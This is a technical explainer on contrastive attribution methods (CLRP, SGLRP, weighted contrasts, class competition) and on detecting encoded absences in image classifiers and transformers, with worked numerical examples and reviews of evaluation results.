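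Both findings can be right. Strengthening the zebra's region and weakening the elephant's is enough to show which animal matters, but not which stripes matter. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) likewise reports that LRP can locate objects better than any other method tested, but only with carefully chosen rules, and that the results depend on the network's architecture.

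### Subtracting the map for "not this class"

CLRP accepts that the two maps will be similar and tries to cancel what they share. For a class with logit S, it has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary LRP map R, starting with S at the class.
2. Compute a dual map for "not this class", also starting with a total of S.
3. Subtract the dual map from R, pixel by pixel.
4. Replace every negative value with zero.

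The contrastive map is max(0, R − R_dual). Gu and colleagues give two ways to build the dual map. The first, CLRP1, divides S equally among all the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a logit of 20, each of the others receives about 0.02, so the dual map is close to an average over all of them.

CLRP2 keeps the single class but reverses the sign of all its weights in the last layer, so evidence against "zebra" now counts for "non-zebra". The idea comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which describes a "dual unit" with negated weights for each output unit. CLRP2 also works for a unit inside the network, where the other units in the same layer do not represent its opposite. Gu and colleagues used it on eight units that were active for a photograph of a toyshop. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight, while CLRP2 linked one to the toy lion, another to the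 gorilla and another to the panda.

Conservation gives both maps the same total, so one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling. Gu and colleagues point out that rescaling by the maximum value would let a single noisy pixel affect the whole result.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write CLRP1 as a single backward pass that starts with S at the chosen class and −S/(N − 1) at each rival, where N is the number of classes. For A in the four-pixel example, the starting values are 5, −2.5 and −2.5. One pass is enough because the shares depend on activations and weights but not on the relevance, so subtracting at the output gives the same result as subtracting at the pixels. Softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP) changes only the starting values.

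Sixt and colleagues print a formula for CLRP that starts each rival with its own logit instead of an equal share, which gives different numbers. The method also needs the chosen class's logit, S, to be positive. If S is negative, both maps change sign, and step 4 keeps the half it should remove. The sign of a logit has no meaning of its own, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Starting with a positive value such as 1 instead of S avoids the problem and changes only the scale of the map.

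Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one map from the other does not fix their convergence. If the two maps differ by only a thousandth, CLRP shows that difference, and rescaling it for display makes it look as strong as any other map. The difference can still highlight the right animal, as it did for the zebra and the elephant, but a reader should know how small it was. Because relevance is conserved, dividing the total of the CLRP1 map by S gives the fraction of relevance that differed between the two maps.

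### The four pixels under different input rules

The classifier's logits are A = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, B = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ and C = x₁ + 3x₄, and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0). The classifier has no hidden layers, so only the rule for the pixels applies.

With the z⁺ rule, pixels 1 and 2 contribute 3 and 2 to A, so the LRP map is (3, 2, 0, 0). For the dual map, CLRP1 assigns 2.5 each to B and C. Pixel 1 supplies three quarters of B's logit and pixel 2 one quarter, so they get 1.875 and 0.625. Pixel 1 supplies all of C's logit, so it gets all 2.5. The dual map is therefore (4.375, 0.625, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the LRP map gives (−1.375, 1.375, 0, 0), and setting the negative value to zero gives the CLRP map, (0, 1.375, 0, 0).

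This result sensibly identifies which visible pixel favours A over its rivals. LRP, by contrast, ranks pixel 1 first, although that pixel adds the same amount to A and B. Iwana and colleagues show the same fault in a small network, where LRP gives the most relevance to a unit that feeds two classes equally. But pixel 3, the pertinent negative that CEM finds, gets no relevance because its value is 0 and the z⁺ rule multiplies by that value.

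Under the zᵝ rule with bounds 0 and 1, pixel 3 contributes 2 to A because it is off and has a weight of −2. The three contributions to A are then 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 7, and dividing the logit of 5 in these proportions gives (2.14, 1.43, 1.43, 0). B and C have no negative weights, so the dual map stays the same. Pixel 3 now has the highest value on the contrastive map, 1.43, ahead of pixel 2 with 0.80.

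Pixel 4 still receives no relevance. It has no weight for A, and its weight for C is positive, so being off gives it no relevance there either. The CLRP map would be the same if C's weight on pixel 4 were 50 instead of 3, even though raising pixel 4 to just 0.08 would then bring C level with A.

Recoding the pixels produces yet another answer. Suppose off is −1 and on is 1, and someone adjusts the weights so that every image keeps the same logits. With the basic rule, an off pixel now has a value to multiply by, and CLRP1 gives these results:

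| Input rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| zᵝ, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Basic, pixels from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 3.75 |

The same classifier and the same image produce three different top pixels. The last row is the most misleading for anyone looking for a pertinent negative, because turning pixel 4 fully on leaves A ahead of C by 5 to 4. The zᵝ rule gives the same map for both codings if the user changes the bounds to match the coding.

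The zᵝ rule agrees with CEM here partly by coincidence. If B's weight on pixel 3 were −2 instead of 2, turning the pixel on would lower A's and B's scores equally and could not change the class, but CLRP1 would still give the pixel 0.60. This relevance means that the pixel's darkness contributes a larger share of A's score than of the other classes' scores, which does not imply that the pixel must stay dark for the classifier to choose A.

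CLRP2 has another weakness on this input. With pixels 1 and 2 fully on and pixel 3 off, A's logit is as high as any image can make it. There is no evidence against A, so computing the dual map requires dividing by zero under both the z⁺ and zᵝ rules. If the program guards against this by returning an empty dual map, CLRP2 reduces to plain LRP, and pixel 1 ranks first again. A network with thousands of units below the output is unlikely to have this exact problem, but the example shows that CLRP2 never uses the rivals' weights, so it cannot directly remove evidence that A and B share.

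*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, traces many of their failures to unreported choices. A CLRP map, for example, is hard to interpret if the rule for the first layer and the range of pixel values are not reported.

### What clipping removes

If both maps conserve relevance, the CLRP1 map sums to zero before clipping, so the negative relevance that clipping removes equals in magnitude the positive relevance it keeps. In the z⁺ example, clipping removes −1.375 at pixel 1 and keeps 1.375 at pixel 2, which is 27.5% of A's logit.

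A pixel can have a negative value and still support the class. Pixel 1's value is −1.375 because it accounts for a smaller share of A's positive contributions (60%) than of the dual map (87.5%), but turning it off would lower A's probability from 72% to about 67%. Hiding the negative value may keep the reader from wrongly concluding that pixel 1 is evidence against A.

In other cases, clipping removes the most useful value in the map. For example, to explain why the image is not a B, we can compute the map for B with the zᵝ rule, which gives (0.14, 0.43, −0.57, 0) before clipping. The negative value at pixel 3 means that the pixel being off supports the other classes more than it supports B, and turning it on would change the answer to B. Clipping deletes this value and leaves only the positive values at pixels 1 and 2, which are already on.

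CLRP2 can lose evidence in the same way. If pixel 3 has value 0.2, it is the only pixel that counts against A, so the z⁺ rule assigns it all of the dual map's relevance, 4.6. The difference is (2.76, 1.84, −4.6, 0). The −4.6 correctly marks pixel 3 as evidence against A, though it is far too large, since pixel 3 lowers A's logit by only 0.4. Clipping then removes this evidence from the map.

In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), Gu still includes clipping in the definition of CLRP. Clipping makes a cleaner picture of the zebra, but storing the unclipped map and drawing its negative values in a second colour seems better. For CLRP1, those values also form the clipped map for "not this class", so they show which parts of the image favoured the other classes without extra computation.

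### Dark pixels and missing objects

Relevance on blank areas can reveal a recognisable missing part. Bach and colleagues trained networks on digits with white pixels set to −1 and black pixels to 1, so that blank pixels could also supply evidence. With the basic rule, the open top of a 4 got positive relevance for "4" and negative for "9", because a 9 has a stroke there. The blank left side of a 3 supported "3" and counted against "8". When they flipped the blank pixels with the highest relevance, the 3 turned into an 8.

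Plain LRP, without any contrast, came close to finding a pertinent negative here. Digits make this easier because their strokes appear in predictable places. A first-layer unit in these networks could also receive input from the whole image, so it could have a negative weight for ink where an 8 would have its left side.

Networks for photographs usually begin with small filters, such as the 3 by 3 pixel filters in VGG16's first layer. A simplified edge filter might look at just two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. It responds most strongly when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. For that input, the z⁺ rule assigns all the filter's relevance to the bright pixel, while the zᵝ rule assigns half to each, so the right pixel also receives relevance for being dark.

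In a photograph of a zebra, this credit goes to the dark side of an edge, such as a black stripe, where nothing is missing. The filter would treat the edge of a dark elephant against a bright sky the same way.

A missing object leaves no such trace. If a unit deep in the network responds to tusks and the photograph contains none, its activation is 0. The z⁺ rule multiplies that 0 by the unit's weights, so the unit gets no relevance for any class, even if the network would have chosen "elephant" had the unit been active. The zᵝ rule can't help at that depth because it measures from the highest possible value, and ReLU activations have no upper limit.

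## Choosing which classes to subtract and testing the map

When CLRP1 explains the class "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra next to an elephant, it weights all the other classes equally, so it subtracts as much for "teapot" as for "elephant".

Penalizing all the other classes equally can also cancel evidence for the target class, as Iwana and colleagues demonstrate with a small network. Its only classes are zebra, elephant, tiger and tabby cat, and the picture shows a zebra and an elephant on grass. Under the z⁺ rule, "zebra" sends 60% of its relevance to a stripe unit and 40% to a grass unit. "Elephant" sends 70% to a trunk unit and 30% to the grass unit. "Tiger" and "tabby cat" have low logits because hooves count against them, but the z⁺ rule ignores negative weights, so both send all their relevance to the stripe unit.

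CLRP1 gives each rival class a third of the penalty. The stripe unit gets 60% − 67% = −7%, which clipping sets to zero, and the grass unit gets 40% − 10% = 30%, so the map for "zebra" highlights the grass.

### Weighting rivals by their probability

SGLRP avoids this by subtracting most from the rivals with the highest probabilities. If y_t is the softmax probability of the chosen class and yₙ is the probability of a rival, the starting values are

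- y_t(1 − y_t) for the chosen class
- −y_t · yₙ for each rival

Each value is the rate at which y_t changes as that class's logit rises. They add up to zero, as CLRP1's starting values do, and the rest of the backward pass is the same. If "elephant" has 95% of the rivals' combined probability and the two cats share the rest, the stripe unit now keeps 60% − 5% = 55%, and the grass unit keeps 40% − 28.5% = 11.5%.

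In the four-pixel case, A, B and C start with about 0.201, −0.191 and −0.010. Dividing these values among the pixels in the same z⁺ proportions as for CLRP1 leaves pixel 1 with −0.033, which is clipped to zero, and pixel 2 with 0.033. Pixel 3 still gets nothing. Pixel 2's value is 16% of A's starting value, compared with 27.5% under CLRP1. The fraction is smaller because B now makes up 95% of the penalty, and B's map is more like A's than C's is.

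On photographs, Iwana and colleagues found that SGLRP's advantage over CLRP was clearest when the network had many classes similar to the target, as with the water ouzel, since ImageNet has about 60 other kinds of bird. SGLRP did badly when the object filled the whole picture or was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. They attribute the second failure to the other classes overwhelming the target. This can happen because the total penalty always equals the relevance that the target class starts with, however improbable the other classes are.

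When a prediction is very confident, the clipped map can come out empty. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the class leads by about 17 logit points, so the class starts with no relevance. Dividing every starting value by y_t(1 − y_t) fixes this. The class then starts with 1, and each rival starts with minus its share of the rivals' combined probability, a share the program can compute from the rivals' logits alone.

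### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses the same shares to make any back-propagation attribution method contrastive. Its argument starts from a weakness of explaining one logit at a time, which is that a pixel's attribution can change even when no probability does. For example, adding 10 to pixel 1's weight in all three classes of the four-pixel classifier changes the logits to 15, 14 and 11 but leaves every probability the same. Pixel 1's attribution for A, its value times its weight, still jumps from 3 to 13. *Beyond Softmax*, by Oh and Noh, makes the same criticism of class activation maps, a family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM.

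Wang and Wang's weighted contrast is

φ_t − Σ αₛφₛ

where φ_t is the attribution map for the chosen class, φₛ is the map for a rival, and αₛ is that rival's share of the rivals' combined probability. In the four-pixel case the shares are 0.953 for B and 0.047 for C, and the result is (0.09, 1.05, 0, 0). Adding 10 to a pixel's weight in every class leaves it unchanged, because the shares add up to 1 and the extra 10 cancels.

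For gradient methods, the weighted contrast is provably equal to an explanation of the softmax probability, apart from its scale. A user can therefore compute it in one backward pass by applying the method to the probability instead of the logit, without making a separate map for each of 1,000 classes.

Wang and Wang consider SGLRP insufficiently justified because it uses the softmax gradient only as a starting value. The four-pixel case supports their criticism. SGLRP sets the total of each rival's map by the rival's probability, while the weighted contrast keeps each map's own total. The change to pixel 1's weights leaves the classifier's predictions identical, but SGLRP's value for pixel 2 falls from 0.033 to 0.013.

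They also compare two simpler contrasts, using photographs of 200 kinds of bird and Grad-CAM maps. Subtracting the average of all the rivals' maps changed almost nothing, because the many irrelevant species diluted the few that mattered. They treat this averaging as the contrast in CLRP, but CLRP1 subtracts more, because it gives the rivals a total equal to the chosen class's logit. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map made the maps for the top two species exact negatives of each other, and they contained no information about the third. For one bird, the weighted contrast showed that the head supported the third species, a shiny cowbird, more than the first, a groove-billed ani.

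To test the weighted maps, Wang and Wang selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 10%. They kept the regions that counted for or against a class and blurred the rest. For the bird photographs, the runner-up began with 29% of the top two classes' combined probability:

| Regions left sharp | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Those that count for the runner-up | 41% | 78% |
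| Those that count against the runner-up | 42% | 14% |

The ordinary map failed the second test, because keeping only the evidence against the runner-up class made that class more probable. But the test favours the weighted map, because that map explains almost the same comparison between two classes that the test measures. Wang and Wang found that maps of the logit located the object better.

### Comparing classes pixel by pixel

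Subtraction removes evidence that a class shares with a rival, even if that evidence separates both of them from everything else. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, try to keep such evidence by making the classes compete at each pixel:

1. Compute an attribution map for every class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax to the classes' attributions, after dividing them by 0.1 to exaggerate their differences. This gives each class a share of the pixel.
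3. Set the pixel to zero for any class whose share is not at least 0.01 above an equal share. Otherwise, multiply the attribution by the share.

Multiplying each of the four pixel values by its weight, and scaling the maps so that the largest entry is 1, gives 1 for A and B at pixel 1 and 0.33 for C. A and B each get half of pixel 1, which is above the equal share of one third, so it stays in both maps at 0.50. CLRP and SGLRP both removed this pixel from A's map, but here it stays because it helps A and B against C. At pixel 2, A gets 96% and keeps 0.64, while the pixel is removed from the maps for B and C. Pixels 3 and 4 stay at zero because zero times any share is zero.

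The set of classes to subtract can contain classes that the user names, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable classes. Using only the most and least probable classes will often miss the difference between similar classes, because the least probable class is rarely the one a user would confuse with the prediction.

The current version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), argues that maps are unspecific mainly because they explain logits. It reports improvements for 18 attribution methods on seven network architectures, with the largest improvement doubling the score.

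### One rival, all rivals or probable rivals

The choice depends on the question. The table gives pixel 2's relevance under the z⁺ rule, as a percentage of what A starts with:

| Rivals subtracted | Pixel 2 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| B only | 15% | The user asks "why not B?" |
| C only | 40% | The user asks "why not C?" |
| B and C by probability | 16% | Nobody has named a rival |
| B and C equally | 27.5% | The user wants to know what sets A apart from the other classes in general |

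Probability weights seem the best default, but they give a class with a low predicted probability almost no influence on the map. A doctor who wants to know why a scan doesn't show a rare tumour should name that tumour as the rival, because the weighted map will mostly reflect the contrast with more likely classes. When one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, the weighted map is almost the same as the map for that rival, as it is here for B.

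Equal weights are the hardest to justify because, with 1,000 classes, their effect depends heavily on which classes the data set happens to contain. For example, 60 bird classes together get 60 times the penalty of one elephant class.

### The pointing game and patch removal

Researchers have mostly tested these maps in two ways. One is the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Gu and colleagues noticed that always pointing at the centre of an ImageNet photograph did surprisingly well. They therefore kept the strongest pixels that together held a given percentage of the map's total relevance, and counted a hit only if those pixels lay inside the box.

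Both versions of CLRP beat LRP at every percentage on AlexNet and VGG16. Guided backpropagation, an older method that passes gradients back through the network and blocks the negative ones, did better than CLRP on VGG16 when only the strongest pixels remained.

Patch removal tests whether the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier. Gu and colleagues found the highest value in the map for the correct class and covered the 9 × 9 pixels around it with the average of those pixels over the data set. They then measured how far the class's output fell, averaged over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

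| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

CLRP1 improved on LRP by 29% on AlexNet but by less than 4% on VGG16. Guided backpropagation had clearly the best score on VGG16, although Gu and colleagues describe its maps as nearly the same for every class. This suggests that the test mainly measures whether a map highlights the most prominent object. If a photograph contains only a zebra, a map that doesn't depend on the class can still highlight the zebra's head.

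Iwana and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the test on the class with the second highest probability, which often corresponds to a different object. They used VGG16 and patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide. For the correct class, SGLRP lowered the probability more than LRP and CLRP did at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did slightly better than SGLRP from 5 pixels upwards.

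For the second class, SGLRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell below CLRP. Covering the point that LRP selected made the second class more probable, presumably because the patch hid part of the main object. The second-class result is the most convincing evidence for SGLRP, since a map can't succeed here just by highlighting whatever stands out.

In their version of the pointing game, SGLRP again beat the other LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when the map kept fewer than 67% of its positive pixels, and SGLRP was more accurate above that. These are percentages of the number of pixels, while Gu and colleagues used percentages of total relevance, so the two sets of curves are not comparable.

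Walter and colleagues tested maps on grids of four ImageNet photographs, which make it easier to detect a map that ignores the class. With ResNet-50, guided backpropagation placed only 35% of its relevance in the correct photograph, compared with 25% for an even spread. Competition between the classes raised this share to 89%. It also raised the share for Grad-CAM from 72% to 91%, and for gradient times input from 40% to 56%. The method had an advantage in this test because it was given the four classes in the grid. On ordinary scenes from the COCO data set, the share of relevance inside the object rose by only about 4 percentage points on average.

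They also removed the highlighted pixels from a photograph of a zebra and a bison, for which the network gave "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that guided backpropagation highlighted for "bison" reduced the zebra probability to 0.00, so those pixels can't have been specific to the bison. Removing the pixels highlighted for "bison" after competition between the classes left the zebra probability at 0.97.

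### What these tests leave out

A pertinent negative would usually fail the pointing game, which uses boxes drawn only around what is in the image. If adding stripes would turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra, the missing stripes fall inside the box around the horse. If adding a carriage behind the horse would turn it into a carriage scene, the missing carriage falls outside the box and counts as a miss.

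Patch removal has a similar limitation, except when the patch happens to add a missing feature. The patch has the average colour instead of black, so covering a dark area brightens it. Suppose the average brightness in the four-pixel case is 0.5. Covering pixel 3, which is absent, turns it half on, which lowers A's probability from 72% to 27% and changes the class to B. Covering pixel 2 lowers A's probability only to 60%. A map that highlighted pixel 3 would therefore score well. In a photograph, though, a grey square doesn't add stripes or a carriage, so the test provides no information about absent objects.

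Cui and Fan object to both kinds of test. The pointing game assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and fail the test. Removal tests measure the effect of one part while the rest stays in place. If the head and the stripes are each enough to identify a zebra, covering either one barely changes the output, even though the network uses both.

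Cui and Fan would instead measure the difference between the sum of the attributions and the output they are meant to explain. This detects lost relevance, but it can't replace the other tests, because even a meaningless map can have the right sum.

More recent evidence supports their doubts. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 15 attribution methods on ten networks. As a control, they added a smooth blob in the centre of the frame, which does not depend on the image. The blob scored higher than every method on two measures of how well a map overlaps the object, because ImageNet's objects tend to be large and central.

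They also tried a standard removal score, which correlates the relevance of the hidden regions with the change in output. Its averages ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across methods and networks, well within the typical variation of 0.23 between images. Hiding a region barely changed the output of these networks, so the score couldn't separate good maps from bad ones.

### Lost relevance in transformers

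Many current image and language models are transformers, which need extra LRP rules. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. Its attention layers compute a weight for each pair of tokens and use it to mix information between them. Both the weights and the information depend on the input, so a rule has to divide relevance between the two.

One rule treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the information they weight. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance equally between the weights and the information, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain that this second step doesn't conserve relevance because part of a softmax's output does not come from its inputs. A softmax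 gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much relevance is lost in an image transformer. AttnLRP's rule kept 29% of the relevance, and the constant-weight rule kept 82%. The constant-weight map was worse at locating the object, so a user choosing by pointing accuracy would pick AttnLRP's rule, even though it loses more relevance.

Some newer image transformers also merge patches from layer to layer, and AttnLRP has no rule for this. Nishankar and colleagues extended it in the obvious way, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing, and compared it with their own method, HiLRP. The totals below are fractions of the logit, so 1 would mean that nothing was lost:

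| Network | Extended AttnLRP: total | Extended AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: total | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The zeros come from normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Doubling every input to such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient times the input adds up to zero. HiLRP avoids this by treating the scaling factor as a constant, but as little as 13% of the logit remains at the pixels, even though its rules conserve relevance between the layers above. None of these losses showed in the pointing scores, which were good because a map that adds up to zero can still have its highest point in the right place.

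This matters for CLRP, which relies on its two maps having equal totals. Suppose the maps for "zebra" and "not zebra" both start with a total of 10, but 8 reaches the pixels in one and 3 in the other. Their difference adds up to 5 even if both maps are spread over the pixels in the same proportions, and CLRP would show the shared evidence as evidence for the zebra. If both maps lose the same fraction, only the scale changes. Anyone applying CLRP to a transformer should therefore record both totals before subtracting, and distrust the result if the totals differ much.

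### The difference between two words in a language model

A language model chooses its next token from tens of thousands, most of them irrelevant to any particular question, so subtracting a single rival token is often the natural choice. Arras and colleagues did this for verb forms. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". They used LRP to divide the difference between the two logits among the preceding words, and checked whether the relevance fell on the verb's subject, here "keys". The relevance scores in the resulting map should add up to the logit difference.

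They tested six models on about 29,000 examples from real text. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, for three of the models:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random relevance | 8% | 28% | 24% |

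AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama, and the constant-weight rule did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. But the results show that conserving more relevance doesn't guarantee a more accurate map.

Even the best maps were less focused than these figures suggest. On the Llama model, only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, compared with 13% for random values. AttnLRP did worse than random values on another score, which required every word outside the subject to have zero or negative relevance. A positive value on a word is therefore weak evidence that the word determined the verb.

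A map also scores better on this test for highlighting a word that is present. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb is singular partly because "key" has no "s". Relevance on "key" identifies the right word, but we would have to add the "s" and run the model again to show that the missing "s" matters.

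## Finding absent concepts in photograph classifiers

A missing "s" is easy to test by adding it and running the model again. A photograph lacks thousands of things that might matter, so it is hard to know what to add. Hesse and colleagues look for candidate concepts in photographs that contain them. If a unit becomes less active when the snout of a particular dog breed appears, part of its activation on other photographs depends on that snout being absent.

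They call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept, with the rest of the input unchanged, lowers the unit's activation:

activation with the concept < activation without the concept

The unit can be inside the network or can be a class's output. A concept is any set of patterns that affect the unit in the same way. People add names such as "dog snout" afterwards.

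### How a network encodes an absence

The simplest mechanism combines a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a source of positive input, which Hesse and colleagues call the positive potential. Without this input, the receiving unit's total would be zero or negative whether or not the concept was present, and ReLU would return 0 either way. The positive potential can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the bias, a constant that the unit adds to its total.

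In the four-pixel classifier, A's logit is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃. Pixels 1 and 2 raise the logit and pixel 3 lowers it, so the logit encodes the absence of pixel 3. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), an attribution that multiplies weights by values assigns pixel 3 a score of zero, which hides its negative weight.

Attribution methods usually miss encoded absences in photographs because people normally compute the map for a class on images of that class. For example, they compute the map for "Border collie" on photographs of Border collies, which seldom have another breed's snout in them. The images that activate a unit most don't help either, since a concept that suppresses the unit will rarely appear in them.

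### Two ways to find the suppressing concept

Non-target attribution applies an ordinary attribution method to images from the wrong class:

1. Choose the class t whose output needs explaining.
2. Collect images from other classes.
3. Compute the attribution map for t on each image, using a method that keeps negative values.
4. Look at the regions with strongly negative values. Whatever they contain lowers the output for t, so that output probably encodes its absence.

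For class A, we could use the image (1, 0, 1, 0), which the four-pixel classifier assigns to B. The map for A is now 3, 0, −2 and 0, so pixel 3 has a nonzero value. For the class C image (0, 0, 0, 1), the map for A is zero everywhere. Pixel 4 has no effect on A's logit, so A does not encode its absence.

Step 3 rules out some of the methods described earlier, because LRP with the z⁺ rule never produces negative values and CLRP clips them. Walter and colleagues also compute maps for several classes on one image, but they use them to remove shared evidence. Hesse and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros, which gives little negative attribution to a suppressing concept whose values are close to zero. This is slightly at odds with their objection to treating black as absence.

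The second procedure, visualisation by minimisation, starts from a unit instead of a class:

1. Slide a window over the images in a data set and record how strongly the unit responds to each patch.
2. Keep the patches with the lowest activation.
3. Insert them into images that activate the unit strongly, and check that they lower its activation more than random patches do.

For A in the four-pixel classifier, the image with the lowest logit has pixel 3 on and everything else off.

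A program can also generate such an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how to start from random noise and adjust it until a unit responds strongly, and mentions in passing that the technique can produce "a very negative example as well". Without constraints, the result is mostly noise that resembles an adversarial example. Patches from real photographs avoid this problem, but each contains several things, and you can't tell from the patch alone which of them suppresses the unit.

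In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng had already found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations often look very different. These findings gave a reason to look beyond a unit's strongest responses.

### Two small networks with known answers

The first test copies a circuit from the fruit fly's visual system. Some of the fly's neurons respond to motion in one direction, and motion in the opposite direction inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly react appropriately.

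Hesse and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to do the same with pairs of video frames. The first layer detects left-to-right and right-to-left motion separately. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and the other averages them. If each detector gives 1 for its own direction of motion and 0 otherwise, a left-to-right video produces outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a video with both motions produces 0 and 1.

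Integrated gradients explained the averaging output correctly. For the subtracting output, it highlighted only the left-to-right motion, which is half of what the output computes. Non-target attribution on the two-way video gave the right-to-left motion negative values, and the least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion. For the averaging output, the lowest activation was zero, which correctly indicated that the output encodes no absence.

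The second network, whose weights were learned, sorted 32 × 32 images by whether they contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. Its "no green" output had a positive weight from a unit that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. Ordinary attribution for "no green" highlighted the red and blue pixels, although every image has those. Green appeared in the "no green" map, with a negative value, only when Hesse and colleagues computed the map on images that contained a green pixel.

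The "green" output encoded the absence of the other colours because training had given the two outputs mirrored weights. Those colours carry no information about the class, so a network can encode an absence that does not help with its task.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images until the class changes. It identified the green pixel but couldn't show whether the classifier relied on the pixel's presence or its absence. CEM should do better on an image without green. It can only add to the image, so any green pixel it returns must be missing from the input. It still wouldn't show whether the new pixel raised the "green" output or lowered the "no green" output.

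### Inserting patches into ImageNet photographs

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for networks trained on ImageNet, so Hesse and colleagues tested whether the patches found by minimisation suppress a unit when they appear in other photographs. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a unit is a channel, which is one filter applied at every position in the image. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, put a 48 × 48 patch in a random corner of each, and averaged the activation over all images and units.

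| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches serve as a control, because pasting anything into a photograph covers part of it and adds unnatural edges. They lowered the activation only slightly. The least activating patches cut it by another 65% in VGG19 and about 80% in ResNet-50, though they cover only about 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph. The figures for the ViT-B/16 transformer are the lowest activation at any token, so they are not comparable with the other two rows.

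They ran the same test with an older notion of absence from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), by Mu and Andreas. That method marks the parts of each image where a unit is active and searches for a logical formula, using AND, OR and NOT, that describes them. The formula for a unit that responds to lakes might be "water AND NOT boat". But the NOT only means that the unit's active regions rarely overlap with boats, which would also be true if the unit ignored boats. Inserting the NOT concepts had almost no effect. On the VGG19 units whose formulas included a NOT concept, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with the NOT concept.

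Nearly every unit had a patch that suppressed it significantly: all 512 in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that image classifiers systematically encode absences. This is probably true but a little less surprising than it sounds, because a unit with some negative weights will usually have some pattern that lowers it, and searching a whole data set for the lowest response is a good way to find one. The counts also don't measure how often such patterns affect a decision.

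In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues took every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the late-layer unit that mattered most to the prediction, and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the predicted class for 84% of the images, while random patches changed it for 8%.

A patch showing another dog can also add evidence for that dog, so Hesse and colleagues repeated the test while preventing any unit's activation from rising above its original value. The patches then changed the class for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore depended on units becoming more active, and suppression alone changed about one more decision in twenty than random patches did. They describe this as a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one unit per image.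 It still shows how much encoded absences matter better than the original test does, and it suggests a modest effect.

### What dog classifiers rule out

To identify the suppressing concepts, Hesse and colleagues picked ResNet-50 units that contributed at least 5% of a class's total positive attribution. They compared each unit's most activating patches from that class with its least activating patches from the whole validation set. The units often responded to features of their own class and were suppressed by features of a closely related class. For example, one unit that mattered for Border collies encoded the absence of features typical of Leonbergers, a much larger long-haired breed.

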